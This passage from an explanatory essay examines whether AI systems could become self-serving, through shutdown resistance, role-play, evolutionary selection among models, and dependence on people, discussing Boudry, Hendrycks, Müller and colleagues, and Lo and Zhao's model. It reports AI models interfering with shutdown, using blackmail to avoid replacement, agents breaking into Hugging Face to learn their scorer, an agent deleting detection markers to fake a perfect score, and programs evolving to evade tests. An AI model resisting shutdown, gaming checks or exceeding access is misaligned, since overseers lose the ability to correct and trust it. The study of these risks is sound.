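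Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), it reported that some still interfered with shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the original result but not all of it. The wording still made a large difference, and interference also depended on how strongly the instructions suggested that the model's own survival was at stake.

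That sensitivity fits a second explanation, that a model may play the part of a threatened machine because the situation resembles a familiar story. Critics raised this objection to an Anthropic experiment in which models in a fictional company sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. The scenario included both a threat to the model and a secret it could use, as a thriller would.

Role-play would explain the behaviour without showing that the model has a lasting drive to survive. The behaviour could still cause harm, because an agent with access to real email can send a real threat while playing a part. The remedy depends more on the explanation. If the cause is conflicting orders, clearer instructions should solve the problem, while a model that slips into a role may need different training. If the model is protecting its task, developers would have to change what it gains by finishing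 or make its interference less likely to succeed.

### Harm without a survival motive

Agents can also cause serious harm for reasons unrelated to their own survival. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

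Bostrom expected agents to value information as a means to their goals, just as they might value resources or survival. An agent trying to do well on a test has a reason to learn how the scorer works, even if it will stop running when the test ends, and instructing it to accept shutdown would not remove that reason.

On METR's account, the attack resembles the boat-racing program's circling for points more than an attempt at self-preservation, although these agents, unlike that program, could reach other people's computers. METR's conclusion is an inference about motive, and an agent's written reasons may not match what caused its behaviour.

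## Would selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it can foresee that a shutdown would stop it from playing. Selection doesn't require such foresight. Populations of bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the resistant ones survive and multiply. If AI systems evolved in this way, some could come to serve themselves even if nobody intended it and they had no instrumental goal to pursue.

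### Evolution without a wish to survive

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply to AI. The members of a population must differ from one another, some of the differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring must tend to inherit those differences. This assumes that something makes copies. (*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* disputes even that, using simulations of populations whose members never reproduce.)

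None of these conditions requires a wish to survive. Suppose that office workers share AI assistants by copying them to colleagues, and that 1% of the assistants have a setting that makes people slower to delete them. If an assistant with the setting leaves 1.1 copies in each round for every copy that another assistant leaves, the share of assistants with the setting changes from *p* to

*p*′ = 1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*).

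After 49 rounds, more than half of all assistants have the setting. This can happen even if the workers have never heard of the setting and the assistants have no information that anyone can delete them.

Now suppose that routine updates remove the setting from some of the copies that have it. If each round removes it from more than one in eleven of those copies, the losses outweigh the 10% advantage and the setting dies out. Developers can therefore stop a self-serving trait from spreading without removing it from every copy in each round, unless a version appears that survives the updates.

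### Who copies AI models

AI models meet Lewontin's conditions at least loosely. They differ, some attract more users and investment than others, and new models inherit weights, training data or methods from earlier ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats modified models and agents as the counterparts of offspring and compares the choice among existing variants to Darwinian selection. When a later model inherits improvements that an earlier one learned, the process is closer to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

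People decide which AI models to copy. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most of the variation comes from large changes that engineers make deliberately. Developers also borrow from competitors, so a new model has no clear set of parents. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI is at most a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal for the opposite reason, because they copy themselves but do not vary.

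Evolution does not require the ability to replicate independently. A virus relies on a cell to copy it, yet it evolves quickly. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention, which is too strict as a general rule about evolution. However, whoever controls the copying can influence which traits spread, and two experiments with self-copying programs show how much.

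### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs competed for memory and processing time. He wrote one program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and set the system to introduce occasional random errors. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

Programs of about 45 instructions then evolved. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites could not multiply without a host, but they were shorter and so took less time to copy. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved to capture the parasites' processing time and use it to copy themselves.

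Ray wrote the rules that favoured fast copying, but he did not write any parasites. Like the tapeworm, the parasites that evolved depended completely on others and served themselves. However, they had no assigned purpose to abandon, because Ray wanted to see what would evolve. Tierra shows that selfish behaviour needs little machinery. It is weaker evidence about whether a useful tool would become selfish while its makers were trying to keep it useful.

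### Programs that played dead

The computer scientist Charles Ofria did try to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, while studying how they cope with mutations in a similar system called Avida. "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the episode. After each mutation, the system moved the new program to a separate test environment and measured its copying speed. The system deleted the program if it copied itself faster than its parent.

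Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers and to copy quickly otherwise.

Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main population. Certain calculations sped up the programs' copying, and the programs then evolved to perform them only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could still outbreed its rivals. Ofria finally stopped them by tracking copying speed in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

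Ofria had a clear intention and could delete any program he liked, but his test selected programs that passed it, whether or not they behaved as he intended. The programs had no concept of a test and no wish to deceive. This matters for AI because developers also use tests to decide which models to keep. The comparison has limits. Avida's programs copied themselves over a great many generations with small, random changes, while a developer releases a few heavily redesigned models a year. Ofria also noticed the problem and solved it.

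### Breeders and open ecosystems

In "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" (1991), the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years. They expected people to design the first ones, which would then reproduce and change into something else. They expected this evolution to be extremely fast, because the organisms could alter their own design and pass on the improvements directly.

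Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the argument to commercial products instead of artificial organisms in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich, he expects companies and governments to try to beat their rivals by adopting the most effective AI agents and letting those agents make more and more decisions. He thinks the agents will tend to be deceptive and to seek power. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where animals can return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that AI systems far more capable than people would have either reason to be kind to them.

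In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI". Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, selfish copying then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

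Such a system would not need to be cleverer than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. The three researchers also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to escape that control, as pesticides select for resistant pests. In the office example, the updates would select for a version of the setting that survives them.

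They think breeding is risky as well. Farmers selected for milk, wool or larger grains, none of which made the animal or plant harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system evade control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed every human player and are no harder to control than before. This fits Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, while an agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at getting around the software that restricts it.

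### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover both blind selection and breeding by humans, so showing that AI meets them does not show which kind of selection AI undergoes. Blind selection tends to favour animals that fight for food and mates, but dog breeders have often selected for meekness and obedience, and they kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. AI developers similarly try to remove signs of deceit or hunger for power.

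Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But such systems would be dangerous because they served their makers rather than themselves.

Hendrycks's argument relies on commercial competition, which can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why that would favour selfishness in particular.

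However, some faults in an AI system are harder to see than a plane crash because they please the customer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, many users protested that they missed its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment had kept the model in service longer, but the company still decided when to retire it.

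Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that online platforms may select AI systems for holding people's attention, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that the resulting harm would come from human motives such as profit, as it does with cigarettes. That is right when a company wants its users hooked, because the system then does what the company intended. But if a company wants a helpful assistant and users' ratings push it towards flattery, the system departs from its purpose in a way that keeps it in use. Such a system is mildly self-serving even though people make every choice in the process.

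Boudry and Friederich also consider a clever AI system that hides its selfishness from its selectors. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers successfully selecting against it, and that they know of no good reason to expect this. Ofria's programs evolved to evade a test without any selfish intention to begin with, which answers the first objection. The second still applies to commercial AI, because nobody has shown such a build-up there.

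### Dogs, crops and weeds

The comparison with domestication is less clear-cut than either side suggests. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species came from a wider range of relationships than the human control people commonly assume. Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as their criterion, but acknowledge that most house cats don't meet it because they choose their own mates.

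Applying that criterion to the systems in this debate separates them quite well:

| Population | What makes the copies | What decides which ones last |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | The dogs, with mates that breeders choose | Breeders' preferences |
| House cats | The cats, mostly with mates of their own choice | Survival, and care from people |
| Commercial AI models | Developers and users | Tests, sales and company decisions |
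| Ofria's programs in Avida | The programs themselves | Copying speed, and passing Ofria's test |
| Tierra's programs | The programs themselves | Copying speed and resistance to parasites |

Crops can come to depend on people for their survival. Maize seeds stay attached to the cob, so the plant cannot spread them and would soon die out without farmers. But some weedy rice descends from cultivated rice that regained the ability to scatter its seeds, and it now competes with the crop in the same fields.

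Barnyard grass, a weed, is a harder test of the idea that intelligent selection prevents selfishness. Farmers in Asia weeded their rice fields by hand, pulling up the plants they recognised. Over many generations, some barnyard grass came to look like young rice. The farmers knew what they wanted, but like Ofria they could act only on what they could detect. Unlike commercial AI models, however, the weed reproduced on its own. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right to emphasise who controls reproduction, though people who depend on AI systems may find it harder to refuse to copy them, as in the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

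Feral dogs keep many features that people bred into them, and animals that escape human control do not generally revert fully to their wild ancestors. An escaped AI system would likewise start with the habits its training had produced, including helpful ones, and selection would then favour the habits that helped it spread.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and that people would struggle to eliminate them completely. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The exceptions tend to involve hosts that have had no time to adapt. For example, a fungus that people have spread around the world has contributed to the presumed extinction of about 90 amphibian species. Defenders of computer networks can adapt much faster than amphibians,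 but the long history of parasites and hosts living together is weak evidence about a new kind of parasite.

### How close AI is to uncontrolled evolution

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. One of the closest cases is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The agents vary, inherit code from their parents and succeed at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring.

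That choice did not give the researchers full control over what evolved. In a separate experiment, they scored agents on how well they avoided making up the results of software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results. The researchers caught it because they could read every change in the archive.

Boudry made his case in "Domesticated, not feral", a July 2026 commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They accepted that this ability did not evolve, but argued that it could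 make an ecosystem possible. In their view, the possible harm is so great that regulators should act before the evidence is conclusive.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point about outward behaviour but says it applied to all breeding until recently. Dog breeders, for example, worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This claim is too strong if developers use a model's behaviour to decide whether to keep it or build on it. Even then, selection would need many generations to have much effect, and developers usually respond to deception by training against it.

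A single act of self-copying is not evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting its own code
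- whether rewards, sales or the need to avoid deletion favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to resources such as web browsers and cloud computers

They would have developers keep records of each agent's descent and ban agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Boudry, like his critics, supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, so their disagreement affects policy less than its tone suggests.

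### People and AI as one evolving unit

Selection might also act on people and AI together. More than a billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and their descendants became the complex cells of animals and plants. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, considers whether people and AI could likewise form a new unit of selection. In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people could become components of a larger entity coordinated by AI, as described in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

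In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) requires that combinations of people and AI differ from one another, reproduce as combinations and pass on their traits to the new combinations, so heavy reliance on AI would not be enough. Today's language models do not meet this test. Developers retrain and update them, and the models may affect which people prosper, but a person and a chatbot do not together produce another such pair.

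People and AI systems could come to reproduce as a unit in at least two ways. AI systems that copy themselves and evolve separately could come to depend on people, and people on them, so closely that the two reproduced together, although their interests might conflict along the way. Alternatively, families could pass AI systems on. If every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used, each pairing of person and AI would descend from earlier pairings. This would require only a stable rule for passing the systems on, with no change to human genes. But human generations last decades and developers replace AI models within months, so something of the parents' systems would have to survive many upgrades.

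Companies could change faster. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, records and training methods, the company's owners could copy the system into new companies that resembled the first. Competition might then favour the combinations of company and AI that spread best, and staff who followed the system's routines would be more likely to keep their jobs. Franchise chains already copy their routines through manuals and training courses, and AI would make the copying more exact.

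These are conditions for recognising a transition, and Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey does not predict one. He also describes a less cooperative outcome, a cancer that spreads between dogs. It began with the cells of a single dog, escaped the controls that normally limit cell growth, and has since evolved as a separate lineage, though it still cannot live without dogs.

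Even a successful union might leave people with little control. One of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which regulates the whole cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which has survived because the cell needs the energy it supplies, but has lost most of its genes and its independence. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that started the process.

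## Does mutual dependence keep machines useful to people?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule over people but treat them kindly, because the machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. On this view, people might end up in the mitochondrion's position, but they would live comfortably.

### Butler's conjecture

Butler made the prediction in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He compared people's future position to that of horses and dogs, which are treated well because people depend on them. If everybody died, he wrote, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without their animals. He expected this dependence to last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which seemed very remote to him but possible, since people were working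 towards it.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people depend on hens for eggs and often keep them in cages. Machines that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them available, but this need would not be a reason to keep them free or contented. Butler was also writing partly in jest. He claimed that meat-eating had made animals happier, and he ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved they were already enslaved. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that treating machines as separate beings was a mistake, because a tool is an extra limb for whoever uses it.

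He returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), in which a scholar in an imaginary country answers two objections. The first is that machines can't reproduce because people have to make them. The scholar replies that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says clover has no reproductive system. He considers people part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the bee is part of the clover's. The second objection is that a machine which stops serving people will soon become extinct, so machines must always be servants. The scholar answers that a servant can become a master by small steps. He thinks people who lost every machine, and the knowledge of how to make more, would die out within six weeks.

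Clover gives nectar to the bees that visit it. Some orchids offer bees nothing and attract males by imitating female bees, so like the tapeworm they depend on another species without being useful to it. Whether such a plant can prosper depends partly on whether bees can tell it apart from flowers that offer nectar, and on what it loses if they stay away.

### When helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. They assume that AI systems compete and pass on their behaviour to later versions, a process that Boudry and Friederich would accept only as a marginal case of evolution. They then ask when selection would favour systems that help people.

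The model's population consists of copies of AI models, each using the same amount of computing power. Copies that share weights or a training recipe form a lineage, such as one company's family of models. Time passes in periods of three months to a year, each covering one cycle of training and deployment.

In each period, a copy behaves in one of two ways. A self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies. An aligned copy uses a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao use "aligned" only to mean that a copy gives up resources to help people, whatever goals the system may have.

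Most periods are normal, but each has probability *p* of a shock that hits every copy at once, such as a failure of shared software, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. Copies then survive only if somebody restores them. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. At *s* = 1 they restore only aligned copies, and at *s* = 0.5 they don't distinguish. A lineage may also be able to restore its own copies. The table shows how many copies each one leaves, on average, for the next period.

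| | Normal period | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | *m*(1 − *c*) | *s* *h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> |
| Self-directed copy | *m* | (1 − *s*) *h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> |

Here *m* is the number of new copies that a self-directed copy can pay for in a normal period. People's capacity to restore copies is *h*<sub>H</sub>, and the lineage's own capacity is *h*<sub>A</sub>.

Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage over others. If aligned work makes people richer or more numerous, they can do more for every lineage, including those that contributed nothing, but only the helpful lineage has spent resources on the work. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people single it out for support. Soybean plants do something similar when they supply less oxygen to root bacteria that fail to provide them with nitrogen.

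Suppose that helping takes a tenth of a copy's resources and that a shock strikes once in 50 periods, so *c* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.02. Suppose also that people target perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share *f* of its copies is aligned, the lineage grows by a factor of *m*(1 − 0.1*f*) in each normal period and by a factor of *f* *h*<sub>H</sub> in a shock. After 49 normal periods and one shock, its size is proportional to *f*(1 − 0.1*f*)<sup>49</sup>.

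| Aligned share of the lineage | Final size, compared with the largest |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 8% |

A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock and then disappears. A wholly aligned one survives the shock with all the help people can give, but helping people slows its growth in every normal period. A lineage in which one copy in five is aligned ends up about 13 times as large as the wholly aligned one. Lo and Zhao therefore describe alignment as a hedge, like an insurance policy.

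### The favoured share

If people help only by restoring copies after shocks, and target better than chance, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1).

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge. It grows when shocks become more frequent or help becomes easier to earn. The second term, leakage, is the protection that self-directed copies get when people restore them by mistake. The third, substitution, arises because a lineage that can restore itself has less need to earn people's help.

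With the same values as before, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | Self-restoration as a share of human capacity (*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>) | Favoured aligned share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 20.4% or more | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 85.5% or less | 0 | 0 |

These results give Butler's conjecture little support. Even when machines depend completely on people and help is perfectly targeted, four copies in five work for themselves. A lineage that can do even a fifth as much restoration as people can has no incentive to help them. If people judge correctly 85% of the time, which would be respectable for a difficult judgement, their help does not affect which behaviour wins.

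The outlook is much better if people also reward useful behaviour in normal periods. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Selection favours full alignment whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, because the expected reward then covers the cost of helping. In the worked case, with a targeting accuracy of only 75%, a reward of 20% would be enough, whereas restoration alone would achieve nothing.

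Commercial AI is probably closer to this second case, since customers pay every month for systems they find useful. But customers may also reward flattery, as they did with GPT-4o, which would lower the targeting accuracy in the model.

### How the incentive wears away

A lineage can spend resources on its own recovery, for example on backups or spare machines, instead of on people. With perfect targeting and *c* = 0.10, each unit of resources spent on helping people yields ten times *h*<sub>H</sub> in restoration. If a unit spent on self-restoration yields more than that, selection favours self-restoration. The change is abrupt, and although the lineage still gives up 2% of its resources for protection, none of it now benefits people.

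Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose that people can repair only a fixed number of machines after a shock, and that each copy's capacity to restore itself starts at a tenth of the human repair capacity available per copy. Once the AI population has slightly more than doubled, human capacity per copy has fallen by more than half, so self-restoration exceeds a fifth of it and the favoured share is zero. The loss of alignment is permanent only if AI systems can keep growing in number without human help. Otherwise shocks reduce their numbers, and alignment can return. The argument fits repairs that take technicians' time better than software fixes, since one patch can serve any number of copies.

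People may also stop targeting. Checking how an AI system has behaved takes effort, while everybody benefits from the good behaviour that checking encourages. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who restore copies regardless of behaviour. In the worked case, even if those who check are never wrong, they must make up more than 71% of the population before selection favours any alignment. The others avoid the effort and get the same benefits, so their share grows until nobody checks. If people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but usually only if enough people already do it.

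This part of the model is the hardest to apply. In the model, checking is an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, and a random member of the public makes each decision. In practice, companies decide which AI systems to repair, and a law could make them check within a few years. But companies also face a free-rider problem, because a company that checks carefully pays for the checks while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

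### Whether the help is enough

Selection could favour some helpful behaviour without favouring enough to sustain people. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If these effects have no upper limit, people need an aligned share greater than

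harm / (benefit + harm),

where "benefit" and "harm" are the effects of one unit of each activity. At a favoured share of 0.10, aligned work would have to benefit people about nine times as much as an equal amount of self-directed activity harmed them. If the share is too low, and AI systems can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines towards zero.

The result is different if AI systems cannot restore themselves. As people become fewer, they can restore fewer copies, so each shock removes more of the AI population. Fewer AI systems do less harm, so people can recover. In one simulation, people needed an aligned share of 0.32 and selection favoured only 0.20, but neither population vanished. AI systems multiplied, people declined, the AI population collapsed and people recovered. If people could no longer restore any AI systems, the next shock would end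 the AI population. With a 2% risk per period and 50 periods in a human generation, the chance of such a shock within a generation is about 64%.

This result is the strongest support for Butler in the model, but it falls far short of showing that machines would treat people kindly. Lo and Zhao prove only that human numbers do not shrink to nothing, so the population could still collapse repeatedly. The proof also requires an upper limit on the harm that AI activity can do, however numerous the systems become.

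When machines depend only partly on people, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which AI systems could restore themselves and people's capacity to restore them grew with the human population. In 52% of the simulations, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to sustain people. Early shocks helped by holding back the AI population while the human population was still growing.

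### Punishment and its side effects

People can refuse to fund or copy AI systems that they judge to be self-directed, without waiting for a shock. Lo and Zhao represent this refusal as a penalty that removes a fraction of the offending system's new copies. In their example, people misjudge one system in ten. Genuine help uses 10% of a system's resources, appearing helpful without being so uses 15%, and operating beyond human control uses 20%.

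Genuine help then wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, fakers lose less from it than they would from helping. If it is larger, helpful systems lose so much when people punish them by mistake that faking becomes the better strategy. Ofria's programs evolved a similar kind of faking, copying themselves slowly only while he was testing them.

Good behaviour that people have established by punishment may not last once the punishment ends. Suppose it ends, helping puts a system at a 5% disadvantage each period, and people no longer favour helpful systems in any other way. Over 50 periods, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value. If people continue to restore helpful systems preferentially, the change can be much slower. In three simulated cases, the population typically took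 between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to come close to its long-run share of aligned systems. An AI population could therefore behave well for a long time after people had lost control of it, even while selection was slowly making it more self-directed.

### What the model assumes

The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured its main quantities. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they describe as illustrative, assuming no self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and enough alignment to sustain people in 2.4%. When people also gave a 20% reward in normal periods, that 2.4% rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and do not estimate the chance of a good outcome.

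A lineage can hedge only if its copies act independently, with some helping people and others not. But copies of one model may well behave alike in the same situation. If they all act together, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the worked case with perfect targeting, selection then favours full alignment only while self-restoration is below about 0.6% of human capacity, rather than below a fifth.

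It is also unclear what would count as a shock. In the model, a shock destroys every copy that nobody restores, and Lo and Zhao know of no records from which to estimate how often this happens. Ordinary faults are much milder. The stoppages when Meta trained Llama 3 left the stored weights, the power supply and most of the chips intact. Software handled almost all of those stoppages, which looks like self-restoration well above a fifth of human capacity, but people would have to do most of the work after a failure that destroyed the weights, the power supply and most of the chips.

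The model probably understates people's influence in one respect. Its AI systems multiply without help in normal periods, whereas real ones need people every day to supply power and chips and to allow them to run. People could use this dependence to reward or punish an AI system long before a disaster, if they could manage without it.

### When people cannot afford to withhold support

When a hospital loses its record system, its managers will want it back within the hour. They will restore whatever works, and few will first ask whether the software had been serving the hospital well. Such emergencies make targeting less accurate. In the worked case, if 29% of restoration decisions were no better than chance and the rest were correct, the favoured aligned share would be zero. Users' attachment to a system can also make targeting less accurate, as it may have done when users persuaded OpenAI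 to bring back GPT-4o.

People who rely on AI for advice may also become worse at judging it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) gives this as a reason why AI developers should aim for more than obedience. A system that mostly does what its users want can still make their decisions worse if they trust it too much or let it judge for them.

In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply their hedging argument to people who stay independent of AI by keeping up skills that don't rely on it. Let *c*<sub>H</sub> be the fraction by which independence reduces a person's number of children in ordinary times, and *p*<sub>H</sub> the chance in each human generation of an AI failure that only independent people survive. Selection favours a share of independent people equal to *p*<sub>H</sub>/*c*<sub>H</sub>, up to a maximum of 1. If independence reduces the number of children by 30% and the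 chance of failure is 12%, the share is 40%. If the chance of failure falls to 3%, the share falls to 10%.

The penalty people can impose on AI systems depends on the share of people who can do without them. In Lo and Zhao's example, about 40% of people must be independent for the threat of punishment to make AI systems comply. Reliable AI therefore weakens people's control over it, because they have less reason to keep the skills they would need to do without it. Bainbridge described the same problem among plant operators.

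As with checking, the appendix relies on differences in human birth rates, but people have quicker ways of preserving a skill. An airline can require its pilots to practise flying by hand, and a hospital can hold a yearly drill with paper records. Both cost far less than the 30% in the example, but the expense recurs every year, and a manager who has never seen the system fail may cut it.

### Institutions that need fewer people

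Companies and governments also depend on people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is much of the reason they serve people. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being necessary. For more than a century, about 60% of United States economic output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

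If AI systems did the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people would have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour would have little incentive to represent them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace people with AI. A company that keeps people in charge will lose to one that doesn't. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers that do not apply to software. People will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which will leave employers with fewer human candidates.

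Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain wealthy, perhaps through investments or government payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Neither outcome requires an AI system to serve itself. Every system could faithfully follow the instructions of the company that owned it, for example by cutting staff when told to cut costs, while the companies, taken together, stopped serving people. Better-behaved AI would therefore do less to prevent these outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

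Governments already support many people whose labour they do not need, including pensioners and severely disabled people. But these people have votes and working relatives, so their position does not show what would happen if almost nobody's work mattered. Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison. Saudi Arabia's government has lived largely on oil and gives its citizens little say, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example suggests that established institutions can survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers. However, both countries still need human officials, soldiers and workers, so neither shows what would happen if a state needed almost none.

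*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption needs a defence, because customers who had lost their wages could not buy the products that fund AI development. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which most activity eventually serves AI operations, so AI-run businesses would presumably be one another's customers. They do not show that the economy could reach that point without a slump that slowed the whole process.

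### Dependence as a source of stability

Masumori and colleagues are more hopeful about autonomous agents than Lo and Zhao, who treat a system's growing ability to keep itself going as a threat to alignment. Masumori's group suggests that an agent that works to keep itself going could be safer than one that merely obeys, if its survival depends on its relations with others. They propose to understand alignment as "compatibility among persistence conditions", meaning that what keeps the agent going must be compatible with what keeps people and other agents going. Masumori calls the aim embeddability, the capacity to fit into an existing society, and contrasts it with obedience.

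Each OpenLife agent needs a budget, access to online platforms, human oversight and recognition by other agents. An agent that cheated the people who run a platform might lose its account. Over about twelve weeks, Masumori and colleagues did not observe the agents trying to seize resources, escape containment or escalate conflicts harmfully. They caution that this does not guarantee safety, because people controlled the agents' resources, monitored their actions and could stop any of them.

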